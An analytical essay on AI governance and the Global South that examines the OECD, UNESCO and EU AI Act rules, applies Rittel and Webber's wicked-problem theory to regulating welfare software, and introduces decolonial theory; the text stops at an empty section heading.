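# Decolonial Critique and the "Wicked Problem" View of AI Governance in the Global South

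## AI governance, the Global South and two lines of criticism

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, principles and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It has grown quickly since 2019, and much of it began in rich countries. Two groups of scholars object to how it works across the world. Decolonial writers, who study how the effects of colonial rule outlast it, argue that the rules present one region's outlook as universal. Policy scholars argue that no single rule-maker can solve the problem of regulating AI. Judging either objection requires some knowledge of the rules and of which countries belong to the "Global South", which is less settled than the term's frequent use suggests.

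### What the rules consist of

The instruments differ widely in force. A statute binds companies and can carry fines, while a declaration of principles commits governments only politically. Technical standards fall between the two. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* describes them as the means of turning abstract principles into specifications that firms can implement and auditors can check. The instruments are now so numerous that *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, set out to catalogue them and assess whether they were gaining traction in the Global South. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance, of which 58 percent came from Europe and North America.

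Three instruments come up constantly. The earliest is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles, which was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich, with four in Latin America and none in Africa. The five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness and safety; and accountability. The Recommendation also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024, partly to cover generative AI. It has no legal force, and non-member countries may sign up to it.

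UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has a far wider base, since UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has 193 member states. It sets out values, principles and policy areas, the first of which is ethical impact assessment. Compliance is voluntary. When it was adopted, UN News (2021) reported that the agency's head, Audrey Azoulay, called it the first global framework of its kind and said it leaves states responsible for applying it "at their level".

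The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a binding law. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The top level bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, must meet detailed requirements. The third level carries transparency duties, and the fourth is unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots.

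The Act also applies outside Europe. Article 2 covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign providers and users of AI when the system's output is used in the Union. A firm in Nairobi that ranks job applicants for a client in Berlin therefore comes under the Act even if its software never leaves Kenya. A European firm that builds the same tool only for sale in Kenya appears to fall outside it, provided nobody uses the output in the EU. The article's "affected persons" are those located in the Union.

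The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first prohibitions applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement, began on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the new dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment also added the ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

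Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026. Governments elsewhere that use the Act as a model are copying rules for high-risk AI systems that the EU has not yet applied.

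Of the three instruments, the one with the widest membership is not binding, and the only binding one comes from 27 European countries. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, find the same mismatch across international bodies. Southern governments have the most say in forums such as the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions lack legal force, and the least in the technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements where the effective decisions are made.

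### Who belongs to the Global South

The Global South comprises the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia and Oceania. The term groups them by their weaker position in the world economy and, for most, their colonial past. The Global North comprises the rich countries, mainly in North America and Europe, that hold most of the power over international rules. The two terms match geography and wealth only roughly. Australia and New Zealand usually count as North, while Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates often count as South although they are rich.

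Some writers prefer "Global Majority" to "Global South". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses it for countries in the same regions that have been economically marginalised and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. Anthony and colleagues use both terms, Global South for states and institutions and Global Majority for people and communities, because the harms do not follow national borders. In the US, one of the richest countries in the world, an algorithm used by health services cut the number of Black patients it identified for extra care by more than half. In AI governance, "North" and "South" therefore refer mainly to governments, and the terms can hide both marginalised people in the North and powerful people in the South.

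Cai and Guan define the Global South specifically for AI, as the countries that hold "non-core positions" in the AI value chain, in infrastructure and in rule-making. This is convenient, but it makes the complaint that the South has little say over the rules partly true by definition, because having little say is part of what places a country in the South. Under the older definition, based on economic position and colonial history, the complaint can be tested against evidence.

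CAS Strategies (2024) reproduces a chart by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI showing which countries took part in seven international AI initiatives, including the OECD principles and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul safety summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. Those 118 included 48 of 54 African states and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but no member of the group of Western European and similar states. The chart measures participation in initiatives with fewer members, since it leaves out the UNESCO Recommendation, which would have given nearly all of the 118 at least one.

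### How far the South differs within itself

Cai and Guan argue that the South is neither a single bloc nor a passive recipient of rules made elsewhere. They place each country on two scales, capability and orientation. Capability covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions, and runs from low to medium-high. They omit a "high" tier because virtually no Southern country comes near the United States or China in all these areas. Orientation is what a government mainly wants from AI policy, which they infer from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships. Combining the two scales gives four types of country. The figures below are theirs, and the readiness ranks come from an index of 195 governments by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

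| Type | Typical approach | Example | AI readiness rank | People online | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Treats AI as a tool for farming, health and schooling | Kenya | 68 | 35% | 19 |
| Rule-balancing | Uses non-binding regional guidelines to keep its options open | Indonesia | 46 | 73% | 198 |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Builds its own capacity and promotes its own rules | India | 27 | 65% | 296 |
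| External-embedding | Adopts templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Cambodia | 118 | 68% | 10 |

The boundaries between the groups are soft. Uruguay, which Cai and Guan call a borderline case, is in the external-embedding group although it ranks 55th for readiness, ahead of both South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th) in the sovereignty-shaping group. Cambodia has a larger share of its people online than India. Cai and Guan concede that they examined only about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, and that their capability tiers rest partly on estimates. The scheme would be weak as a ranking and is more useful as a reminder that averages conceal a great deal. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, for example, gives averages on the Global Index on Responsible AI of 55 for Northern countries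 and 27 for Southern ones.

These differences affect what governments want from the rules. Development-first countries tend to resist a governance agenda centred on the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models, because their pressing concerns are crop warnings, clinics and digital identity. The Gulf states want computing power and a role as regional hubs. Brazil wants legislation that protects rights while leaving room for industry. Showing that today's rules reflect Northern priorities therefore would not establish a single set of Southern priorities to replace them.

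China is the hardest country to place. Anthony and colleagues count it as part of the Global South. Okolo and Raji call it a "notable exception" to the concentration of AI resources in the West, credit it with 69.7 percent of AI patents against 14.2 percent for the United States, and name Baidu among the companies that set standards in practice. Cai and Guan place China outside their four types, as a third rule-making power beside the United States and the EU. They attribute its influence to Huawei and Alibaba cloud services, freely downloadable models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and diplomacy. They work at a Chinese university and describe Beijing's initiatives warmly, so readers may discount some of the tone, but the placement seems right. China makes leading models and has proposed a new world organisation for AI, so it is not on the margin, even if its private AI investment in 2025 was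 $12.4 billion against $285.9 billion in the United States. Many arguments that "the North" writes the rules do not address China's position, though they need to.

India is hard to place for a different reason. It belongs to the South by history and income but is a member of several bodies where the North makes rules. It chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD, and is one of the few members from outside the OECD and the EU, along with Brazil and Senegal. In 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in its series held in the South. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, praises India for putting Southern priorities at the core of the discussions. Cai and Guan are less enthusiastic. They write that India, Brazil and the Gulf states can speak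 for poorer countries but also pursue their own industrial advantages and are "not necessarily faithful agents" of the South as a whole.

### The two criticisms

The decolonial criticism is that AI rules reflect one region's outlook but are presented as universal. Anthony and colleagues, who are policy analysts, give a mild version of it. They argue that principles such as "trustworthy" or "human-centered" AI contain assumptions about resources and access that hold in the North and often fail elsewhere. The OECD principle of transparency may be an example, since it asks developers to provide information that lets people challenge a decision that harms them, which assumes they can reach someone able to hear the challenge. Anthony and colleagues point out that multinational firms tend to keep their responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, and that a complainant in the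 South typically reaches a regional sales office. Decolonial scholars go further. Drawing on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano and on Ramón Grosfoguel and Walter Mignolo, they trace such assumptions to coloniality, the ranking of peoples, labour and knowledge that colonial rule set up and that, they argue, survived independence. They argue that better consultation will not be enough, because the fault lies in whose knowledge counts when the problem is first defined.

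The wicked-problem criticism concerns what kind of problem AI regulation is. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, distinguished "tame" problems, which can be fully stated and whose solutions can be checked, from "wicked" ones. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, including that they have no definitive formulation and no point at which they are solved. Scholars who consider AI regulation a wicked problem conclude that no single law or world agency could settle it and that several institutions should share the work. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. It calls efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature" and defends today's scattered arrangements as the best fit for a complex, fast-moving technology. But "premature" implies that the time for consolidation might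 come, whereas waiting will not help if the problem is wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense.

The two lines of thought arose separately, decolonial critique in Latin American social theory and the wicked-problem view in American planning, and neither implies the other. A critic of the Northern slant in current rules could still support a single world authority, provided Southern governments had an equal hand in designing it. Someone who considers AI regulation a wicked problem could see nothing colonial about it, and might accept many rule-making centres even if most of them were in Washington, Brussels and Paris. Having many centres also creates difficulties, and a good part of them fall on weaker states. Cai and Guan describe governments that take data protection law from Europe, cloud services from American firms and infrastructure from China, leaving their own regulators to reconcile rules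 that were not designed to fit together.

Both lines of criticism concern framing, meaning a way of stating a problem that settles which causes, harms and remedies count. On the wicked-problem view, no statement of the problem is neutral, so whichever one a law adopts is a choice. Decolonial writers ask who made that choice, and from where. Cai and Guan would challenge both camps on more material grounds. In their judgment, inclusion depends less on representation in governance talks than on whether a country can test a model, regulate what its ministries buy and obtain computing power. Africa has about 260 data centres, while the United States has between 4,400 and 5,400, depending on the source.

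## What a wicked problem is, and whether AI regulation is one

The wicked-problem criticism rests on the claim that AI regulation is a kind of problem that nobody can state completely or solve for good. Whether that is true depends on the original definition of "wicked", because later writers have applied the word to almost anything difficult.

Horst Rittel introduced the term "wicked problem" at a seminar in Berkeley in 1967. The organiser, the systems theorist West Churchman, was exploring whether lessons from managing the space programme could help with the problems of cities. Rittel responded with a list of ten differences between scientific and social problems. Head (2022), in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, recounts that Rittel had earlier helped to refine the rational planning methods he now attacked. Rittel and his colleague Melvin Webber turned the list into a conference paper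 in 1969 and then an article, *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973). In the article, they used "wicked" to mean something closer to "malignant", or "tricky" in the way of a leprechaun, than to "evil". Few people cited the article for two decades, but by 2021 it had more than 17,000 citations on Google Scholar.

### The argument of 1973

Rittel and Webber were criticising a fixed order of work that planners in the 1960s had borrowed from engineering: understand the problem, gather information, analyse it, devise a solution and carry it out. This order suits what they called tame problems, which can be very hard but have a clear task and a clear end. Examples are forcing checkmate in five moves and finding the structure of an unknown compound.

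Rittel and Webber argued that planners cannot collect all the information about a social problem before thinking about solutions, because the information they need depends on the solutions they have in mind. A planner trying to understand poverty, for example, may attribute it to a weak economy, poor schooling, bad health or something else. If the cause is poor schooling, the remedy is better schooling and the planner needs exam results, whereas a weak economy calls for investment and jobs, and the planner needs employment figures. They concluded that formulating a wicked problem and conceiving its solution are the same process.

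The argument supports a slightly weaker claim, that stating a problem narrows the possible remedies before anyone has compared them. Naming poor schooling as the cause rules out many remedies but leaves many others open, from smaller classes to free school meals, and people who agree on the cause may disagree for years about which to choose.

The article lists ten properties of wicked problems:

1. They have no definitive formulation. As with poverty, each way of stating the problem favours some remedies over others.
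2. They have no stopping rule. A planner stops because time, money or patience has run out, and could always have tried to do better.
3. Their solutions are good or bad, not true or false. People judge them by their own interests and values, and nobody has the authority to set the standard for everyone else.
4. They offer no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution. Its consequences spread over a practically unlimited period, and later ones may outweigh the early benefits.
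5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation". A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it, so trial and error is not available.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions. For street crime, the options run from disarming the police to repealing the laws that make certain acts criminal.
7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. However long the list of similarities with an earlier case, some further difference may matter more than all of them.
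8. One can see every wicked problem as a symptom of another. Street crime may be a symptom of poor opportunities, which have causes of their own, and there is no natural level at which to act.
9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. No rule picks out the correct explanation, so the analyst's "world view" usually decides.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong. Scientists may propose hypotheses that turn out to be false, whereas planners answer for what they do to people's lives.

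To illustrate that each wicked problem is unique, Rittel and Webber imagined a city building a subway under conditions much like San Francisco's. Its planners would be ill-advised to transfer San Francisco's solutions directly, because differences in where people live and how they commute may far outweigh similarities in layout. They could still learn from San Francisco. The same warning applies to a parliament that copies another region's AI statute.

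Rittel and Webber's example of a symptom is even closer to AI. When an office computerises an administrative process, its costs may fall and the work may become easier. But the organisation also becomes harder to change, because the new system reinforces existing patterns and makes them more expensive to alter, and the people who control the information gain power that may discourage later reform. Rittel and Webber used the example to argue against incrementalism, the doctrine of improving policy by small steps, because a low-level success can make the larger problem harder to solve. They were thinking of the computers of the early 1970s, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of machine.

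Rittel and Webber also wrote that it is "morally objectionable" for a planner to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame, or to tame one too early. Taming a problem means fixing one statement of it and one measure of success. When people want different things, this favours some people's aims while looking like technical work. The objection is strongest when the planner hides the choice, because other people can dispute it if the planner admits that a programme deals with only part of the problem, by one measure. Head finds that the article offers little on what should replace expert planning. It recommends an "argumentative" process, in which participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution by criticising one another's judgments.

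### A law on automated welfare decisions

Suppose a legislature has to regulate software that determines who receives welfare payments or selects claimants for investigation. How many of the ten properties does this regulatory problem have?

The properties of wicked problems that concern how people state and explain a problem apply fully to AI regulation. Legislators who think the trouble is fraud will want better detection. Those more worried about wrongful refusals will want limits on error, and those who blame secrecy will require agencies to disclose how the software works. Others will reply that the software merely applies eligibility rules that are too harsh, so a law about AI would not address the problem. A sudden rise in refusals is compatible with all these explanations. The problem can also be a symptom of another, since an agency may automate because it lacks staff, and a budget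 decision may have caused the shortage. The 1973 example of the computerised office fits this case almost exactly. A law that makes the software accurate and well documented may also make it harder to bring the caseworkers back.

The lack of a stopping rule also applies fully to AI regulation. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, trace changes to the US federal government's rules for its own AI. A 2024 memorandum added notice to the people affected, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but removed notice and the opt-out. The rules changed after an election, although nobody had finished solving the problem. Nobody can prove that a list of possible laws is complete either, although drafters mostly choose among a few familiar devices such as notice, audits, human review and bans. The lack of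 a provably complete list does little to distinguish welfare software, because the same is true of designs for a chair.

Four properties of wicked problems hold in part for AI regulation. Some judgments about a welfare system are true or false. If software spreads a claimant's yearly earnings evenly over every fortnight, then bills them for weeks in which they earned nothing, the debt is a mistake regardless of anyone's values. But at a given level of accuracy, a stricter system that catches more false claims also turns away more honest ones. Deciding how many honest claimants a government may turn away to catch one cheat means judging what is good or bad.

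Similarly, a law on AI can be given immediate tests but no ultimate one. An agency can sample its decisions and count the errors, or count the appeals that succeed. But the law may also harm people who hear about the system and never apply, and they appear in no record of decisions. Gaikwad and colleagues propose that legislators ask four questions about a law before any such evidence exists: who is affected, what harm the state tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the outcome. Anyone can check the answers, which is more than the 1973 article would lead one to expect, although a law could pass on all four questions and still leave claimants worse off.

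The claim that every attempt is a one-shot operation is weaker. A legislature can try a scheme in one district, give the law an expiry date or amend it. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems before they applied to anyone. But no legislature can reverse the effects a rule has on people before it is changed. A family that loses its home while waiting for an appeal does not get it back when the rule changes. The one-shot property therefore describes the claimant's position much better than the legislature's.

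Legislators regulating AI can borrow notice, reasons and a right of appeal with some confidence, because these safeguards are far older than computers. This counts against the claim that every wicked problem is unique, although whether the safeguards work depends on local conditions. An appeal form on a website is of little use to most people in Kenya, who are not online. The uniqueness claim is also worded so that no evidence could refute it, since there always *might* be some difference from earlier problems that outweighs the similarities.

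Only the rule that the planner has no right to be wrong fails as a description. Legislators are often wrong and generally keep their seats. In most democracies they have legal immunity for how they vote, and welfare claimants are seldom numerous enough to vote them out. The rule makes better sense as a moral demand, but then it does not separate wicked problems from tame ones, because an engineer who designs a bridge has much the same duty.

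Five of the ten properties hold fully for the welfare law, four hold in part, and one does not hold at all. The law is wicked chiefly because people dispute what the problem is, and much less because mistakes are irreversible. The result would differ for other AI laws. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies, so a decision to allow publication is a one-shot operation. A standard for the file format of labels on AI-generated images is nearly tame. "AI regulation" covers all of these, so any single verdict on whether it is wicked will be wrong about some part of it.

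### Applications to AI

Several writers have nonetheless applied the idea to AI on a large scale. The 2019 report *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance* uses the phrase for the Global South. In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, Gruetzemacher (2018) had already argued that the ordinary term was too weak. "Super wicked" comes from Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore and their co-authors, who devised it for climate change in 2007 and set it out more fully in 2012. A super wicked problem has four features in addition to the original ten: time is running out; central authority is weak or absent; the people who want to end the problem are also causing it; and decision-makers discount the future so steeply that they choose short-term benefits despite strong evidence of later harm.

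Gruetzemacher ranks AI problems in three classes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is at the top. Mass job losses and the military use of AI come next, and both count as super wicked. "Ancillary" problems, such as algorithmic accountability and the automation of health care, are at the bottom. These count only as wicked, and Gruetzemacher sets them aside as less important for the future of humanity.

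The welfare law belongs in the bottom class, and the four features support this. A national legislature is a central authority, and no deadline is approaching. But the state both buys and regulates the software, so it is helping to cause the problem it wants to solve, and savings this year will tempt it to ignore harms that appear later. The ranking is more questionable as a guide to what deserves attention, because it measures importance by humanity's long-run future, which is a framing in the sense of the 1973 article. A government concerned mainly with clinics and digital identity might well put algorithmic accountability first.

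Gruetzemacher found no intergovernmental body dedicated to safe AGI, job automation or military AI. That evidence is now dated, but the OECD and UNESCO texts that came later are not binding, so the lack of a strong central authority remains the best supported of the four features. The claim that time is running out is harder to assess. For automation, Gruetzemacher cites an estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk over two decades, but this forecast does not establish a deadline for action. Climate change is urgent because gases are accumulating in the atmosphere, whereas the urgency in AI comes largely from competition among companies and states, which could in principle slow down. Gruetzemacher thinks this is unlikely because cooperation on AI, unlike cooperation on the climate, would not benefit everyone. He also claims that there are no historical examples of large-scale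 global cooperation, which overlooks the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

As a remedy, Levin and her colleagues also proposed looking for early policies that gain support over time and become hard for later governments to undo. This is the opposite of the worry in 1973, when the computerised office served as a warning about arrangements that nobody could change afterwards. Making a rule hard to reverse is an advantage if the rule is right, but if it is wrong, countries that had no part in writing it may have to live with it too.

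In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) applies each of the ten properties to AGI. Doker presents the article as the first to apply the theory to AGI, although Gruetzemacher had done so seven years earlier. Its weakness is that it often shifts from the problem of regulating AGI to AGI itself. Rittel and Webber used "no stopping rule" to mean that a planner's work on a problem has no natural end. Doker takes it to mean that AGI's development has no natural end point and that AGI may set goals of its own. Similarly, Doker treats the lack of a definitive formulation of the problem as the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. But a legislature can regulate something that has no settled definition, and a perfectly defined technology, such as the car, can still raise wicked problems.

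The article is better on values. Developers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, a task they call alignment, and Doker points out that somebody must decide whose values these are. As evidence, Doker cites the Moral Machine experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The preference for saving the young over the old varied widely between regions. A footnote briefly connects the wicked-problem view to the decolonial criticism by comparing universal ethical rules for AGI with norms that critics known as Third World Approaches to International Law have attacked as Western but presented as universal.

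Doker recommends flexible governance that regulators keep revising as they learn. The advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the theory's claim that every attempt at a wicked problem is a one-shot operation with no opportunity to learn by trial and error. Doker cites the EU's decision to leave AGI out of the AI Act as a one-off decision with lasting implications. Yet the EU amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force, and could have added AGI then. Anyone who favours adaptive rules has to accept that the one-shot property holds only in part.

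Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance*, give similar advice, drawing on complexity science, the study of systems whose many interacting parts make their behaviour hard to predict. They want institutions that can absorb shocks and change their own norms as conditions change, with communities taking part. They consider this especially valuable in the Global South, where "structural vulnerabilities and historical asymmetries" make such institutions both more urgent and harder to build. Complexity of this kind is a reason to think AI regulation has the wicked-problem properties that concern unforeseeable consequences, but it does not show that nobody can state the problem neutrally, since forecasters agree on what a correct forecast is even though the weather is a complex system.

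The link is weaker in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. The title borrows two Sanskrit words that the economist Amartya Sen uses to separate formal rules and institutions (*niti*) from what they deliver to people (*nyaya*), but the study is about North Carolina. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and analysed 49 documents from 19 American states. They mention that AI has the features of wicked problems, but the reason they give, that definitions vary between regulatory contexts, is weak.

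Their findings are more useful than the "wicked problem" label. North Carolina had duties in force that let the state see what AI systems it was using. It had also directed agencies to notify people whom AI might affect, though the document containing that direction says it creates no enforceable right. Provisions for challenging and correcting an AI decision remained advisory. North Carolina has made good progress if the problem is that government does not know what software it runs, but a claimant who wants to overturn a refusal would define the problem differently and find that little had changed.

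### Objections to the concept

The most damaging complaint is that the label fits nearly every policy problem. Rittel and Webber themselves counted "nearly all public policy issues" as wicked. But when Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, the experts saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes. The label therefore covers almost everything when read loosely and almost nothing when read strictly. Food policy, for example, is called wicked because people argue about genetically modified crops and local farming, but the underlying task of feeding a growing population safely is clear enough, and one can find out whether people have enough to eat. The welfare law likewise meets the loose definition but not the strict one.

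Head cites the political scientist Guy Peters for the view that uncritical use has undermined the concept's analytical value. The concept covers a very broad class of problems. This did not weaken the original article's criticism, which was aimed at a style of planning that governments applied across the board, but it is a serious defect if the aim is to set AI apart. Calling AI regulation wicked gives no reason to treat it differently from schools or taxation. Anyone who argues that AI needs several institutions because it is wicked would have to explain why the same does not follow for schools and taxation.

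Counting properties is also unreliable because the ten explicitly overlap, as Raisio, Puustinen and Vartiainen (2018) point out, and several researchers have condensed them for this reason. The original article derives one property from another by saying that work on a wicked problem has no stopping point partly because understanding the problem and solving it are the same process. Doker treats the lack of a final test as a result of those same two properties, since nobody can test a solution without knowing what the problem was and what would count as solving it. The five properties that hold fully for the welfare law therefore amount to only two pieces of evidence, that people disagree about what is wrong and that the work has no natural end.

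*The wicked, wicked problems*, a commentary from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, calls a sharp line between natural science and engineering on one side and policy on the other "highly questionable". Climate modellers, for example, disagree about how far the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. The question is technical, but the answer matters so much morally and politically that the dispute resembles a social one in some ways. The commentary is right about the line, and this weakens the case for handing AI policy to technical experts. Even choosing how to measure the error rate of welfare software involves a moral and political judgement about whether a wrongful refusal should count the same as a wrongful payment.

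Another worry is that the label discourages action. ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), a research brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, observes that people often present such problems as too intractable to define or solve. A minister could take that as permission to do nothing, and Head finds that avoidance and denial are among the seven strategies governments use on hard problems. Conversely, a government that calls a problem wicked to stress its importance may promise a solution that, by definition, it cannot deliver. For AI, the fear of paralysis has little support so far. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the number of American state laws on AI rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, though few of the legislators were probably familiar with the planning theory behind the label.

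Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, want to abandon the concept. They argue that policy scholars had better accounts of public problems before 1973, and replace wickedness with "problematicity", the distance between the people who inquire into a problem. This distance is mainly political and lies in their ideas, interests, institutions and practices. It becomes severe only when the parties deliberately stay far apart and so prevent even partial answers. On this account, skilled officials divide a problem into smaller questions, settle the ones they can and keep others open.

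This works rather well for the welfare law. Parties that will never agree on how generous benefits should be may still agree that anyone refused a payment must receive the reasons in a language they can read. The legislature can enact that requirement and keep debating the rest. Rittel and Webber would warn that such a small success can entrench the system around it, as in the computerised office. They would sometimes be right, but a claimant who needs the reasons this month cannot wait until the parties agree on what causes poverty.

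### Degrees of wickedness

The usual reply to the critics is to give up the sharp division between tame and wicked problems. John Alford and Head argued in 2017 that complex problems vary in how wicked they are, and Head measures this by complexity, uncertainty and divergence of values. A problem that scores high on all three is fully wicked. Alford and Head also produced a grid that classifies problems by what people know about them and how the parties relate to one another.

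| What people know | Parties willing to cooperate | Several parties, each with useful knowledge | Several parties with conflicting values and interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problem and solution | Tame | Communicatively complex | Politically complex |
| Problem but not solution | Analytically complex | Complex | Wicked |
| Neither | Cognitively complex | Wicked | Very wicked |

The grid gives more useful results than a count of ten properties. A duty to give claimants reasons is politically complex because everyone knows what it would involve, but some agencies will resist it. Reducing wrongful refusals without letting fraud rise is wicked, and deciding what welfare software is for may be very wicked. Rittel and Webber held that, with a wicked problem, nobody can know what the problem is before choosing a solution. The grid allows a problem to be wicked even when people do know what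 it is, so it keeps a scale of difficulty but largely drops their claim about framing.

In *Position*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) argues that developers should design AI with the Earth's ecological systems in mind. The paper divides problems in a similar way and recommends a method for each kind. Orienting the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most energy is a tame problem, for which standard methods are enough. When values are contested, developers should map the system and show the trade-offs between aims. When knowledge is lacking, they should explore possible futures and prefer options that work well in many of them. Fully wicked problems require all of these methods, along with continuous monitoring and the ability to revise.

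The scheme is meant for people who build AI, but a legislature can use it too. Checking that software applies the legal age limit correctly is a tame problem. How much to inconvenience honest claimants to catch dishonest ones is a dispute about values, which more data will not settle. Whether automation deters eligible people from applying is mainly a gap in knowledge, which research could narrow. A legislature that confuses the last two will commission studies to settle a dispute about values, or debate a question that needs research.

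Hoppe does not accept that a sliding scale rescues the concept. According to Head, Hoppe argues that problems are intractable because of the political behaviour of the people dealing with them, so intractability is not a measurable feature of the problem itself. If everyone agreed on how many wrongful refusals were acceptable, much of the difficulty of the welfare law would disappear. This supports Hoppe's argument, and it means values explain more of the difficulty than the word "wicked" suggests. But some difficulty would remain, because nobody would yet know how the system affects people who never apply.

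In Hoppe's account, a problem becomes well structured as the people who deal with it come to agree on facts and values. One quick way to reach agreement is to admit fewer people. Hoppe recommends a politics of inclusion instead, but a small group of governments making international rules can easily mistake its own consensus for evidence that the problem is well structured. If the seven countries that took part in every initiative on the UN advisory body's chart agree on what AI regulation is for, the problem will look manageable to them, though by Rittel and Webber's 1973 standard they may only have tamed it too early.

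## Coloniality: Quijano, Grosfoguel and Mignolo on power and knowledge

Coloniality is the ranking of peoples, labour and knowledge that began under colonialism and outlasted it. Decolonial theorists use the concept to explain how a few countries' view of a problem comes to be treated as neutral. Aníbal Quijano introduced it in the early 1990s, in an essay later published in English as "Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality" (2007), and developed it in "Coloniality of Power, Eurocentrism, and Latin America" (2000). Ramón Grosfoguel, from Puerto Rico, and Walter Mignolo, from Argentina, extended it from the economy to philosophy and science.

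### Quijano on race and labour

Quijano came to the subject through economics. He belonged to the dependency school, a group of Latin American political economists who, from the 1960s on, denied that every country develops through the same stages. George Hull (2021), a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, recounts in *Some Pitfalls of Decoloniality Theory* that they saw the world economy as a single system in which a country's condition depends largely on its place. Well into the twentieth century, for example, landowners in Peru could make peasants work without pay. Quijano thought this forced labour served world capitalism, while other economists considered it a remnant of feudalism that development would remove. In his view, the same economy depended on free labour in France and forced labour in Peru, so Peru was not simply at an earlier stage of the same development.

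In his 2000 essay, Quijano explained how race determined who did the forced labour. Colonisers in the Americas treated the difference between conquerors and conquered as a biological one, race, that supposedly made some people naturally inferior. They then assigned work by race. Africans became slaves, Indigenous people mostly became serfs, and paid work was a privilege of whites. Quijano regarded race as an invention with no basis in biology, but the division of labour built on it was real, and he argued that the two reinforced each other.

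Political authority also followed racial lines. When most of Latin America became independent in the early nineteenth century, small white minorities took over states whose people were largely Indigenous, Black or mixed. Quijano argued that independence without a change in society merely gave coloniality new institutions.

*Decolonizing Post-Colonial Studies and Paradigms of Political Economy* (Grosfoguel, 2011) distinguishes colonialism, which requires a colonial administration, from coloniality, which is the oppression and exploitation of some racial or ethnic groups by others after the administrators have gone. Coloniality can therefore exist in an independent state, but the definition does not show that it exists in any particular one or that colonial rule caused it.

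Grosfoguel's evidence is that the rich core of the world economy still overlaps with societies of mainly European descent, and the poor periphery with peoples whom Europeans colonised. He calls Japan the only exception, and says that China, which Europeans never fully colonised, was pushed to the margin through Hong Kong, Macao and military intervention. The overlap is large, but it has shrunk. Singapore, a former British colony, is now richer per head than Britain, and much of the world's paid factory work has moved to Asia. Grosfoguel allows that a few peripheral states may rise to a middle position, but this does not cover a colony that overtakes its coloniser. Quijano's account works best for the Americas before the mid-twentieth century.

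### Grosfoguel's fifteen hierarchies

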